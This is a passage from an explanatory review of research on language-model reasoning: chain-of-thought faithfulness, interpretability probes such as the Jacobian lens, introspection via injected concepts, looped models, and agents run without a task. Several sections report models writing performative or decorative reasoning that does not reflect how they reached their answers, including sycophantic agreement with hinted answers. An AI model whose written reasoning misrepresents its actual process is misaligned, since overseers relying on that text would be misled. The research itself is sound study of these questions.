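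Scalena and colleagues caution that forcing an answer pushes a model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. They also leave open whether the later text does something their test can't detect, such as helping the model with a follow-up question.

### Performative reasoning

A model may also reach its answer before its text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call reasoning performative if a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if still working it out. They studied the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they predicted the final answer from the model's internal activations and forced the model to answer. They also used a second language model to judge, from the text so far, whether the first had settled on an answer.

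On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly require recall, the activations and the forced answers revealed the final choice long before the text did. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, its activations indicated one option with over 90 per cent confidence from the start. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

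As the chain went on, the accuracy of the reader and that of the internal predictions changed at more similar rates on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MMLU-Redux. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where 0 means that the rates were the same. For GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, a smaller contrast between the two question sets.

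Early confidence does not prove that the rest of the chain is performative, because the model's prediction can still change. In another of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. It became about 90 per cent confident in the answer that would be right for Python 2. Then it wrote about the differences between the two versions, and both its text and its internal prediction changed.

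Boppana and colleagues also examined steps in which the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realisation. In DeepSeek-R1's chains for MMLU-Redux, these made up 2.0 per cent of steps when the model was highly confident throughout and 4.5 per cent otherwise. Such steps were therefore more common when the model was less confident, but this does not establish the researchers' conclusion that they almost always reflect real uncertainty. The model's internal prediction sometimes shifted before it wrote that it was reconsidering, and sometimes afterwards.

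Boppana and colleagues found that whether reasoning is performative or genuine depends mainly on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more. The difference may be partly explained by Scalena and colleagues' exclusion of problems that a model could solve without reasoning. Performative reasoning is most likely on those problems, so excluding them would make difficulty seem less important.

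### Starting again from every step

Researchers can also leave the text unedited and have the model continue from different points. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen3 models continue 50 times from each step of their chains and counted how many continuations ended in the original answer. If 26 of 50 did so before a step and 47 of 50 after it, that step raised the rate from 52 to 94 per cent. The researchers call a step consequential if they are confident that it changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

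These figures correspond to a step in a geometry problem where the model wrote that the coordinates of point A might be wrong, then found a sign error. Earlier in the same chain, it had written that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. That earlier step didn't change the rate, although the two steps read much alike.

Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2 per cent of the steps the smallest model wrote with its reasoning mode off and a smaller share with it on. Most chains for the hardest problems had at least one, and chains for easy problems were less likely to have one.

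The model may still use a step that isn't consequential in this sense. In each continuation, the model writes the rest of the reasoning afresh, so the method measures whether a step changed how likely the model was to reach each answer. A program that computes factorials would score zero at every step, because it is certain to reach the right answer from the start, yet each of its multiplications depends on the one before. Du and colleagues similarly point out that when a model reliably evaluates a logical expression, a step that works out part of the expression can be logically necessary and still score zero.

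A measure by Bogdan and colleagues (2025) comes closer to measuring whether a step is necessary. It compares the continuations that follow the step with those in which the model, resampled at that point, wrote something with a different meaning. A very reliable model seldom writes anything different, which leaves few continuations to compare. Resampling is therefore most informative on problems that a model sometimes gets wrong.

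The same caution applies to the paper's finding that the share of chains likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24 to 61 per cent with reasoning mode on. Du and colleagues describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But the continuations included all the later reasoning, so a high rate at the first step may only mean that the model reasons reliably once it starts.

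Another experiment is more relevant to chatbots that elaborate on a user's ideas. The researchers gave the smallest model, in reasoning mode, 100 everyday moral disputes and asked who was in the wrong. Adding a hint that suggested an answer raised the model's agreement with that answer from 37 to 95 per cent and lowered the share of chains with at least one consequential step from 58 to 15 per cent. With the hint, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but the reasoning seldom changed its answer.

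Readers can't easily tell which steps in a chain of reasoning mattered. Du and colleagues asked larger language models to pick out the consequential steps, and the best model reached only about a ninth of the maximum score that noise in the data allows. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent of it on chains that ended in a right one. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell important steps from removable ones with at most 60 per cent accuracy. A chatbot's "aha" or "let me reconsider" is therefore weak evidence of whether it is really reflecting or only imitating reflection.

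### Results that the model can replace

The main objection to calling a step decorative is that the model may have another way to get the same result. Suppose a chain of thought says twice that a journey takes three hours. Altering either sentence alone will have no effect, because the model can use the other. Testing the sentences one at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, although the model needs at least one.

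*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges a weakness in its method of removing single steps. If a model has several independent routes to an answer, removing one step may block only one route. The written steps will then seem not to affect the answer, even if the model uses every route.

Nikankin and colleagues removed many steps from the same chain. They used only mathematics problems that the models usually failed without reasoning, and first removed any sentence that gave away the answer. They then kept deleting steps while the model could still answer correctly from the rest. They could reduce the part of the chain that was just sufficient for the answer to between 18 and 31 per cent of its steps, depending on the model and the problems. Most steps could therefore be removed, but not all of them together. Some of the remaining steps would probably also have seemed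 unnecessary if the researchers had tested them one by one in the full chain, where other steps could replace them.

A model can also recompute a result instead of reading it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much this depends on the difficulty of the task. They took chains that had led to correct answers, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. These are the results for Gemma 2, an older model with 9 billion parameters:

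| Questions | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answer after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BBH, harder reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

When the written steps for the school problems contained a wrong number, Gemma carried on with the right values in 94.5 per cent of cases without mentioning the error. It could do the sums itself, so the wrong number made little difference. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in the steps for the harder arithmetic problems of BBH, 64.5 per cent of the answers were wrong. A written step can therefore seem to have no effect on the answer just because the problem is easy for the model.

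Some of the increase may have other causes, since a model is more likely to get a hard problem wrong even without a planted error. Two people also reviewed a sample of BBH answers that a simple rule had counted as following the planted error, and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40 per cent of them. They still agreed with the overall direction of the results. A Llama model showed the same trend, while a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed planted errors less often in general.

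Jia and Mu also tried steering, but it mostly failed to change whether a model followed, corrected or ignored an error. Zhao and colleagues succeeded with a different set-up. They forced an answer right after the altered step, whereas Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, which gave it time to recover.

If a model recomputes a result from the question, it is not reasoning about its earlier reasoning, even when the result is right. But it might also recover the result from the intact parts of its chain. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by hiding the question and leaving only the corrupted chain. Models, especially larger ones, still sometimes gave the right final answer. They can't have solved the problem afresh from a question they couldn't see, although a chain often restates parts of the question. In these cases, a model that seems to ignore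 its written reasoning is using other parts of it to get around the error. (It may also rely on [computation that it never writes down](#), which tests on the text can't rule out.)

To pass the dependence test, an answer has to change in the way the altered step implies, but most of these studies count any change, including one caused by confusion. An example from Lanham and colleagues is stronger evidence. In the original chain, the model calculated 24 per cent of 30 per cent as 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model then wrote that 20 per cent of 30 per cent is 6 per cent. Since 6 per cent was not among the choices, it picked 4.67. The final answer was wrong, but the model had reasoned correctly from the altered step.

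An experimenter could rule out recomputation by using a number that appears nowhere in the question. For example, the prompt could ask the model to choose a starting number, multiply it by 7 and add 4, and then do the same to the result. If the model chooses 4, the next values are 32 and 228. The experimenter replaces the 4 with a 5 before the model writes anything else. If the model continues with 39 and 277, it must be using the written number, since it can't work out a free choice from the prompt. To test for recursion in the strict sense, the experimenter would make the same kind of replacement inside a subproblem of a larger problem.

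## Intermediate results and self-monitoring inside the network

A model can compute an intermediate result in its layers without writing it down. To test whether the answer depends on such a result, researchers change the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, because editing the text can't show this.

### Copying a pattern

Some multi-step processes inside a network only copy. The best-known example is the induction head, a kind of attention head (a unit within a layer that fetches information from earlier positions in the text). *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines it as a head that finds an earlier match for the current token and copies the token that followed that match.

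Suppose a text begins "blik dov sem blik". If the pattern repeats, the next word is "dov". As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, two heads in different layers work together to predict this. The first adds a record of the preceding token to each position:

| Position | Token | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blik | none |
| 2 | dov | follows "blik" |
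| 3 | sem | follows "dov" |
| 4 | blik | follows "sem" |

The second is the induction head. At position 4, the current token is "blik", so the head searches for the record "follows 'blik'" and finds it at position 2. It then copies the token there, "dov", which makes "dov" more likely to come next.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that this copying doesn't rely on memorised word pairs, so it works even with invented words. It is still reproduction, because the output was already in the prompt. Changing "dov" to another word would change the prediction only because the model would copy the new word.

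Induction heads can also match a word with a related one instead of an identical one. After "Monday, lundi", such a head might help a model continue "Tuesday" with "mardi". A similar mechanism could help a chatbot repeat a user's layered structure in new words.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Switching off the strongest head made a model worse at completing copied sequences, but switching off the same layer's MLP block, which processes each position separately, did at least as much damage. The mechanism is more complex in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so the two-head account doesn't fully explain how a chatbot copies.

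### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for internal steps that go beyond copying in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could answer "Austin" by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might simply have learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

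The researchers traced which internal features contributed to the answer and found a representation of Texas among them. When they swapped it for a representation of another state, the answer changed. A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not explain this change. The model had inferred Texas, which the prompt didn't mention, and used it in a second step to reach the answer.

One example doesn't show how reliably models do this. A later Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), tested it on more questions with a new method for finding the hidden steps.

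### Words that a model is ready to say

At each position in the text, a model maintains a long list of numbers, h, that every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in this list at layer ℓ would affect the list at the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They averaged the effects over 1,000 passages of text to get one matrix for each layer:

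J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

To read the activations at a layer, the researchers multiply them by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations make the model more likely, on average, to say now or later. The researchers use an average because an activation might promote a word in one passage only because of how that passage uses it. They call the tool the Jacobian lens because this kind of matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian.

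The lens assigns each token a direction in activation space, so researchers can also use it to replace one concept with another. They measure how strongly each concept's direction is present, swap the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

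On 50 two-step factual prompts, a swap of this kind made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "spider" had worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". Swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

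In another test, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions about one thing, such as the capital, language and continent of France. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised that to 101. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in a form that the lens doesn't capture, so a failed swap doesn't prove that there was no intermediate step.

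These success rates come from questions written to require a hidden step, so they don't show how often models take such steps in ordinary text. The researchers got a rough indication of this by removing the ten strongest lens directions at each position. At the highest setting, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but it disturbed next-token prediction much less at most positions in ordinary documents. Most next-token predictions therefore don't seem to depend heavily on these representations.

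The removal also reduced performance on school mathematics much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when the model writes out the steps, it doesn't have to hold them internally. A model may therefore be able to handle intermediate steps either internally or in writing.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's studies of its own models. But Li and colleagues, whose earlier work Gurnee and colleagues cite, also decoded the hidden step in such questions and changed the answer by altering that step. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

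### Hidden steps and strict recursion

The Dallas and spider questions each involve one hidden result. Gurnee and colleagues also found two successive hidden results when they gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The first, 21, reached the top of the lens's ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. The second, 42, did so about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, came first only in the final layers. Changing the activations confirmed that these depths mattered to the calculation.

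Here the model uses one of its own unwritten results to produce another, so the example passes the dependence test and comes close to self-application. But it doesn't show strict recursion, because iteration would also give 21, 42 and 49 in that order. The remaining operations, "× 2 + 7", are also still in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store them while it works out the sum in brackets.

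An expression such as (4 + 17) × (3 + 5) would be a harder test, because the model might have to keep 21 while it computes 8. Even this wouldn't settle whether the model recurses, since a transformer could compute both brackets in parallel without suspending any calculation. The experimenter would have to show that the model finished one bracket, held its value while working on the other, and then resumed the multiplication.

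Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the model cannot easily repeat exactly the same operation within one forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model can still imitate a repeating process for as many steps as it has layers, if training gives different layers the same function.

Some evidence suggests that models have a limited ability to hold one thing in mind while doing another. When researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven" as the model copied the word "crookedly". However, a model had trouble with this kind of multi-step calculation when it also had to keep another concept in mind. Strict recursion makes a similar demand, because the larger problem has to remain available while the model solves the smaller one. A transformer can partly avoid this difficulty by using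 attention to retrieve what it computed at earlier positions.

Finding an intermediate concept with the lens also doesn't show that the model is using it. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens had shown "Spanish" in both tasks, but only the first depended on it. Similarly, a model can write out a reasoning step that its answer doesn't depend on.

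The lens is also limited for studying nested structure because it lists single tokens without showing how they are related. "Ann thinks that Ben is lying" and "Ben thinks that Ann is lying" could produce the same list. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise its concepts in ways the lens can't detect, so the lens can neither establish nor rule out a hidden stack.

The title of their paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers argue that the words found by the lens function similarly, because the model can report them and use them in many tasks. They don't claim that models reproduce the brain's architecture, which relies on feedback loops that a standard transformer lacks within a forward pass. They also take no position on whether models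 have subjective experience.

### Detecting a planted concept

A model can use an intermediate result without representing that it is doing so, just as a person can apply a rule of grammar without thinking about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models can notice and describe their own internal states.

He first recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. The difference served as a pattern for the concept of bread. He then told the model that a thought might have been injected into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added the pattern to its activations. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought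 before mentioning the concept, because after mentioning it, the model could have inferred the thought from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective injection layer and strength. Anthropic's publicly available models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Some variants trained not to refuse requests gave many false alarms. Base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, did no better overall than chance.

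An injected pattern could make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, so Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. It did not answer yes more often. The pattern could also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a chance to do so. To test this, Lindsey told the model that if it detected nothing, it could talk about any concept it liked. The model still detected the injected concept in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

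The result depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

Other researchers have confirmed that models can detect injections, but have questioned how well the models can identify what was injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in its trained role as an assistant. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) replicated the detection result in large open models, but found that the models often detected something unusual without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". The models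 also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

This suggests that detection and identification are at least partly separate. Detecting an anomaly requires only comparing the current activations with what would be normal in the context, and Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector as a possible mechanism. *Introspection or entropy?*, a sceptical re-examination with open models, raises another possibility in its title, which is that the model reacts to greater entropy, meaning greater uncertainty about the next token. A model could do this without knowing anything about the concept that caused the uncertainty. Lindsey's control questions make a general loss of confidence a less likely explanation for his own results, but they don't rule it out in other models.

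A LessWrong commenter objects that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* confuses introspective awareness with the detection of an external signal. The experimenter did inject the concept into the model, so it didn't come from the model's reasoning. But the injection also lets the experimenter know what state the model is in and whether its report depends on that state.

Training can also produce the behaviour. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters learned to report injected concepts. It correctly named "volcano", which had not been injected during training, so it wasn't just repeating a memorised answer for that word. However, the model had learned what kind of report to give, so its success doesn't show that it would monitor itself without such training.

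The Jacobian lens gives some idea of where these reports come from. Gurnee and colleagues made a model begin its answer by claiming to have detected a thought. Without an injection, its most likely next word was "elephant", and the lens showed that "elephant" was already present while the model was processing the question. When the researchers injected "lightning" at that earlier point, the model reported lightning. It seems to have retrieved a word it was already disposed to say, which requires access to an earlier internal state but no judgement about how the word got there or whether it makes sense.

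### Why detection is not reasoning about reasoning

To reason about a step in its own reasoning, a model would have to identify the step, work out whether it follows from what came before, and use that judgement in what it does next. Detecting that something is unusual isn't enough. A planted "bread" isn't a step in an argument, so the model has no inference to check.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes somewhat closer. He had a model read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but forced its answer to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into the activations before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say the word was intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced answer didn't have a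 similar effect.

The model therefore based its later judgement partly on its state before the answer, and not only on whether the word was plausible given the text. But this judgement could be a simple comparison between the word that appeared and the word the model had been about to say, and Lindsey proposes a mechanism of this kind. The invented reasons show that the model didn't have a reliable account of how the word had come about.

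Gurnee and colleagues describe a more speculative sign of self-monitoring. They told a model not to think about a concept while it copied a sentence. The concept sometimes appeared in the lens anyway, and so did "damn" and words related to failure. These words appeared much more often in the model trained as an assistant than in its base model. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model evaluating its own thinking, but they haven't shown that the failure caused the words. The instruction alone may evoke them.

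Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four conditions. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, depend on that state, not rely on the model's own written output, and come from an internal representation of the state *as a state of the model*. The last condition separates "bread" from "I am having a thought about bread", and Lindsey says his experiments offer only indirect evidence for it. Meeting all four conditions would not establish recursion in the strict sense, because a model might have one representation about another without applying the same procedure again.

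An experiment could combine the two kinds of evidence. While a model works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the experimenter could replace its internal 21 with 22. If the model answers 51, it has used the altered result. If it reports that the first sum came out as 22, explains that this was wrong and continues with 21, it has also examined a step of its own reasoning. The experimenter would still have to rule out that the model had recalculated the sum from the prompt and guessed the error.

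### Running the same layers again

Looped language models are designed to apply the same operation repeatedly to its own results, by running one block of layers several times before producing a token. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) examines what happens inside four of these models, mostly on school mathematics problems: Ouro, Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted to use loops.

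They ran the loops 128 times and measured how far each layer's activations were from their values in the last round. The distance quickly became very small in every model except Ouro, whose activations kept drifting. In the other models, each layer in the block settled into its own state. A three-layer block, for example, might go through states A, B and C in every round.

The difference depends partly on whether the model re-reads the prompt in each round. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) calls Ouro's design a carry loop, because the model reads the prompt once and then carries it forward only in the loop's state. Huginn and Parcae re-read the prompt in each round. Blayney and colleagues tested untrained networks and found that no design settled without re-reading, and that Ouro's arrangement of layers didn't settle even with it.

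A simple numerical example shows why re-reading can help. Let each new state be half the old one plus 1, where the 1 stands for the prompt. Starting from 0, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If the rule keeps all of the old state instead, the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without limit. In the converted Llama model, the quantity that corresponds to the half was 0.48. This simplified analysis ignores the non-linear parts of the network and doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn.

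The loops also repeat stages of processing. An ordinary transformer tends to combine information from different tokens in some layers and refine its prediction of the next token in later ones. In most of the looped models, each round went through a sequence of stages similar to a comparable ordinary model's. Huginn combined information in a pattern unlike that of any known ordinary model, but a simple classifier could still extract correct answers from its activations more and more accurately for about the first ten rounds, after which the improvement levelled off.

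So a loop can repeat the same stages, refine a result for several rounds and then settle, after which further rounds add almost nothing. But drifting instead of settling isn't a sign of deeper reasoning either. Blayney and colleagues trained small models that differed mainly in how much of the old state they kept. With at most 16 rounds in training, a model that kept a quarter of the old state remained stable when it ran for longer, while one that kept all of it made worse predictions. The researchers leave open whether settling helps or limits reasoning.

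Iteration in these loops doesn't rule out recursion, because a computer's processor also repeats one basic cycle and can still run a recursive program. A looped model could in principle store a stack in its activations, adding to it in some rounds and removing from it in others. To find one, researchers would have to identify a suspended subproblem in the activations and show that changing it alters what the model does when it returns to that subproblem. Blayney and colleagues measured stability, attention patterns and how well the activations predicted answers, none of which would reveal whether the model had a stack.

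## What models do without being asked

In most experiments so far, the prompt or the software around the model triggered the recursive step. A model may be able to take such a step but not do so unasked. Researchers can apply the initiation test to a model solving a problem, by seeing whether it checks its work or goes back on its own, and to a model with no problem to solve.

### Abilities that go unused

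*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares models' written reasoning with people's. It lists 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as checking a step, backtracking, setting goals and assessing one's own knowledge. GPT-4.1 marked where these elements appeared in 192,212 records of reasoning, or traces. Most were chains of thought by 16 text models. The paper's total of 18 models includes a set of 18,000 curated traces for image problems, counted as one model. The researchers also collected 1,346 traces from people thinking aloud as they solved 30 problems, and 450 model traces on the same problems.

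On these shared problems, the models' traces contained every element that people used. The models checked their steps often on well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a known method, but much less on ill-structured problems, which have neither. People checked about as much on both kinds. People also said more about their goals and the limits of their knowledge on ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, while models wrote less about both. Li and colleagues think this fits with models having learned to check their work from training on problems with verifiable answers. The comparison is imperfect because people who think aloud leave out steps they have practised.

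Models also tended to start building a solution straight away, whereas the sequences of elements most strongly associated with right answers often began by picking out the relevant features of the problem. The researchers therefore tested whether telling models to follow a successful sequence would help. For each type of problem, they worked out a sequence of up to seven elements, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into instructions, and put these before the problem. For a dilemma, the instructions were to isolate the competing positions, think of ways to resolve the conflict, and then work out what would follow from each.

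Fifteen models tried 50 problems of each of 11 types. They had originally answered half of the problems correctly. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Models, grouped by accuracy without guidance | All problems | Well-structured | Ill-structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 |
| Middle five | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 |
| Weakest five | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 |

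The strongest five models gained most on dilemmas, at 18.8 points. All five were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so they were strong only relative to the others. The weakest five lost accuracy overall, but their average change on ill-structured problems was indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely within this group. A Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters gained 21.3 points on ill-structured problems and lost 22.7 on well-structured ones, while the much smaller DeepScaleR lost accuracy on both.

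Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use on their own. The instructions were the same for every problem of a given type, so they contained no facts about the particular case. A model that couldn't work out the consequences of a choice would also gain little from being told to. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is demanding, which could explain why weaker models did worse.

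However, the guidance may have supplied the part of the reasoning that the models lacked. Much of the difficulty of an ill-structured problem is deciding what to do first and next. The researchers had already decided this by analysing many successful traces and sorting the problems into types, so the model only had to carry out the plan. Hints on how to break down a problem similarly helped GPT-5.2 in the experiments with models that call themselves. On either interpretation, the models often failed to start the better sequence unasked. An experimenter could learn more about why by giving a model all eleven sets of instructions and letting it choose. If it chose well, it probably had the judgement to pick a good sequence and lacked only the habit of starting one unasked.

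The grading may also have inflated the gains. Many ill-structured problems have no verifiable answer, so GPT-4.1 graded the responses against reference answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. Guided responses might have scored higher partly because they approached the problem as Claude would. This would matter most for dilemmas, where the gain was largest.

### Habits of checking and backtracking

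Some models check their work without being told to. To find out why only some do this, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number puzzle Countdown. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

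Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores. After the same training, Qwen scored about 60 per cent and Llama about 30. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count how often the models verified a result, backtracked, set a subgoal or worked backwards from the target. Qwen did all four much more often than Llama even before reinforcement learning. During training, Qwen's scores rose as it verified and backtracked more, while Llama showed little sign of these habits at any stage. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, generally showed them more often but still seldom backtracked.

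Gandhi and colleagues argue that rewards can strengthen only what a model already does in some of its successful attempts. To test this, they first trained Llama on examples of the habits written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When primed with empty chains of thought, or with placeholder tokens of the same length as the examples, it stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent, so longer text alone was not enough.

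Llama did just as well when every example used to prime it had a wrong solution, as long as the examples showed the right habits. So it learned a way of working from them rather than correct solutions, and reinforcement learning then made that way of working more effective.

Llama learned to check by imitating text in which Claude checked and backtracked, so the habit began as reproduction. After reinforcement learning, though, Llama applied it to its own attempts at the puzzle and scored about twice as high as it did without priming. This is good evidence of self-application, even though the habit came from training. The initiation test depends only on whether something in the present situation requests the step, just as a person who was taught at school to check sums can still do so unasked.

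Qwen's habits may have a similar origin. In another experiment, the researchers selected and adapted mathematical web text to contain more of the four habits, then trained Llama on it. When they then applied reinforcement learning, Llama improved as much as Qwen had. Ordinary training text can evidently teach a model to check its work before anyone rewards it for checking.

Counting these habits in the text has limits. Late in training, Qwen wrote fewer remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried combinations until one worked. It was still testing its attempts, but those tests would not have appeared in a count of written checks. A written check can also have no effect on the answer. The researchers counted any explicit change of approach after an error as backtracking, but not all of these changes would be strict recursion, since a model that abandons a failed attempt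 and starts over has no suspended problem to resume.

### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave models no problem at all. Software ran each model for ten cycles and passed its final response in one cycle to the next as a private note to itself. The model could store information in a permanent memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. Szeider ran six models three times each and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

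| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Szeider calls the patterns systematic production, methodological self-inquiry and recursive conceptualization. "Recursive" is colloquial here and means that the models wrote about themselves. In one run, Opus took up the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after all its planks are replaced, then moved on to theories of consciousness and the idea that its own existence was finite.

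The runs were more heavily prompted than the paper's title suggests. The system prompt told each model that it was an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" and that "you must proactively choose what to explore". It also described the model's unusual situation, including the cycles, the permanent memory and the operator, which made that situation an obvious topic. The software carried each cycle's output forward through a "reflection and plan" template, so, unsurprisingly, all the agents reflected and planned. Szeider nevertheless describes these loops of reflection and planning as emerging spontaneously.

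The operator influenced some runs too. In one, Gemini asked about its purpose, and the operator replied that the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. Gemini then chose emergence as its topic. In the run about the Ship of Theseus, Opus turned to scientific theories after the operator questioned a connection it had drawn to Gödel's theorems. It wrote about finitude after the operator remarked that their exchange was "not an infinite game since I'm mortal". The Claude models averaged about eight messages per run, and o3 fewer than one, so the models that wrote most about themselves also received more outside input.

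All the models received the same prompt, so it can't explain why they behaved differently. Szeider attributes the patterns to training and doesn't claim that they show real self-awareness. With only three runs per model, it is hard to know how stable the differences are. Szeider also set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness in choosing each token, to between 0 and 0.2 wherever the paper gives a value. Low randomness could make repeated runs more consistent, although Grok produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0.

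The Gemini run about emergence contains the clearest case of a model using its own earlier output. Gemini predicted that it would begin the next cycle by messaging the operator, but it began by reading the self-description stored in its memory. It noticed that the prediction had failed and decided that in future it would predict only whether its first action would be internal, such as using its memory, or external, such as sending a message.

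This exchange is iteration rather than strict recursion. Gemini recorded a result, compared it with a later action and changed its method. It had been prompted to explore, but nobody had asked for the experiment. Its conclusion was less impressive than its procedure. It explained that reading its self-description first was "consistent with my nature", but it could have said much the same about sending a message. The broader prediction was also easier to fulfil, because the model had just begun a cycle by reading its memory.

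Text of this kind is also poor evidence of an inner life. Szeider had each of the six models continue each of the 18 runs and rate its own level of experience from 1 to 10, so the models were often judging a history that another model had written. In one case, their ratings of the same history ranged from 1 to 9.

### Negative pheromones

In one of the o3 runs, the model chose to study ant colony optimisation, a family of algorithms in which simulated ants mark good routes so that later ants are more likely to follow them. The marks are modelled on pheromones, the chemical trails that real ants lay on the way to food. The model proposed adding "negative pheromones" that would mark bad routes and repel the ants, and described the idea as new.

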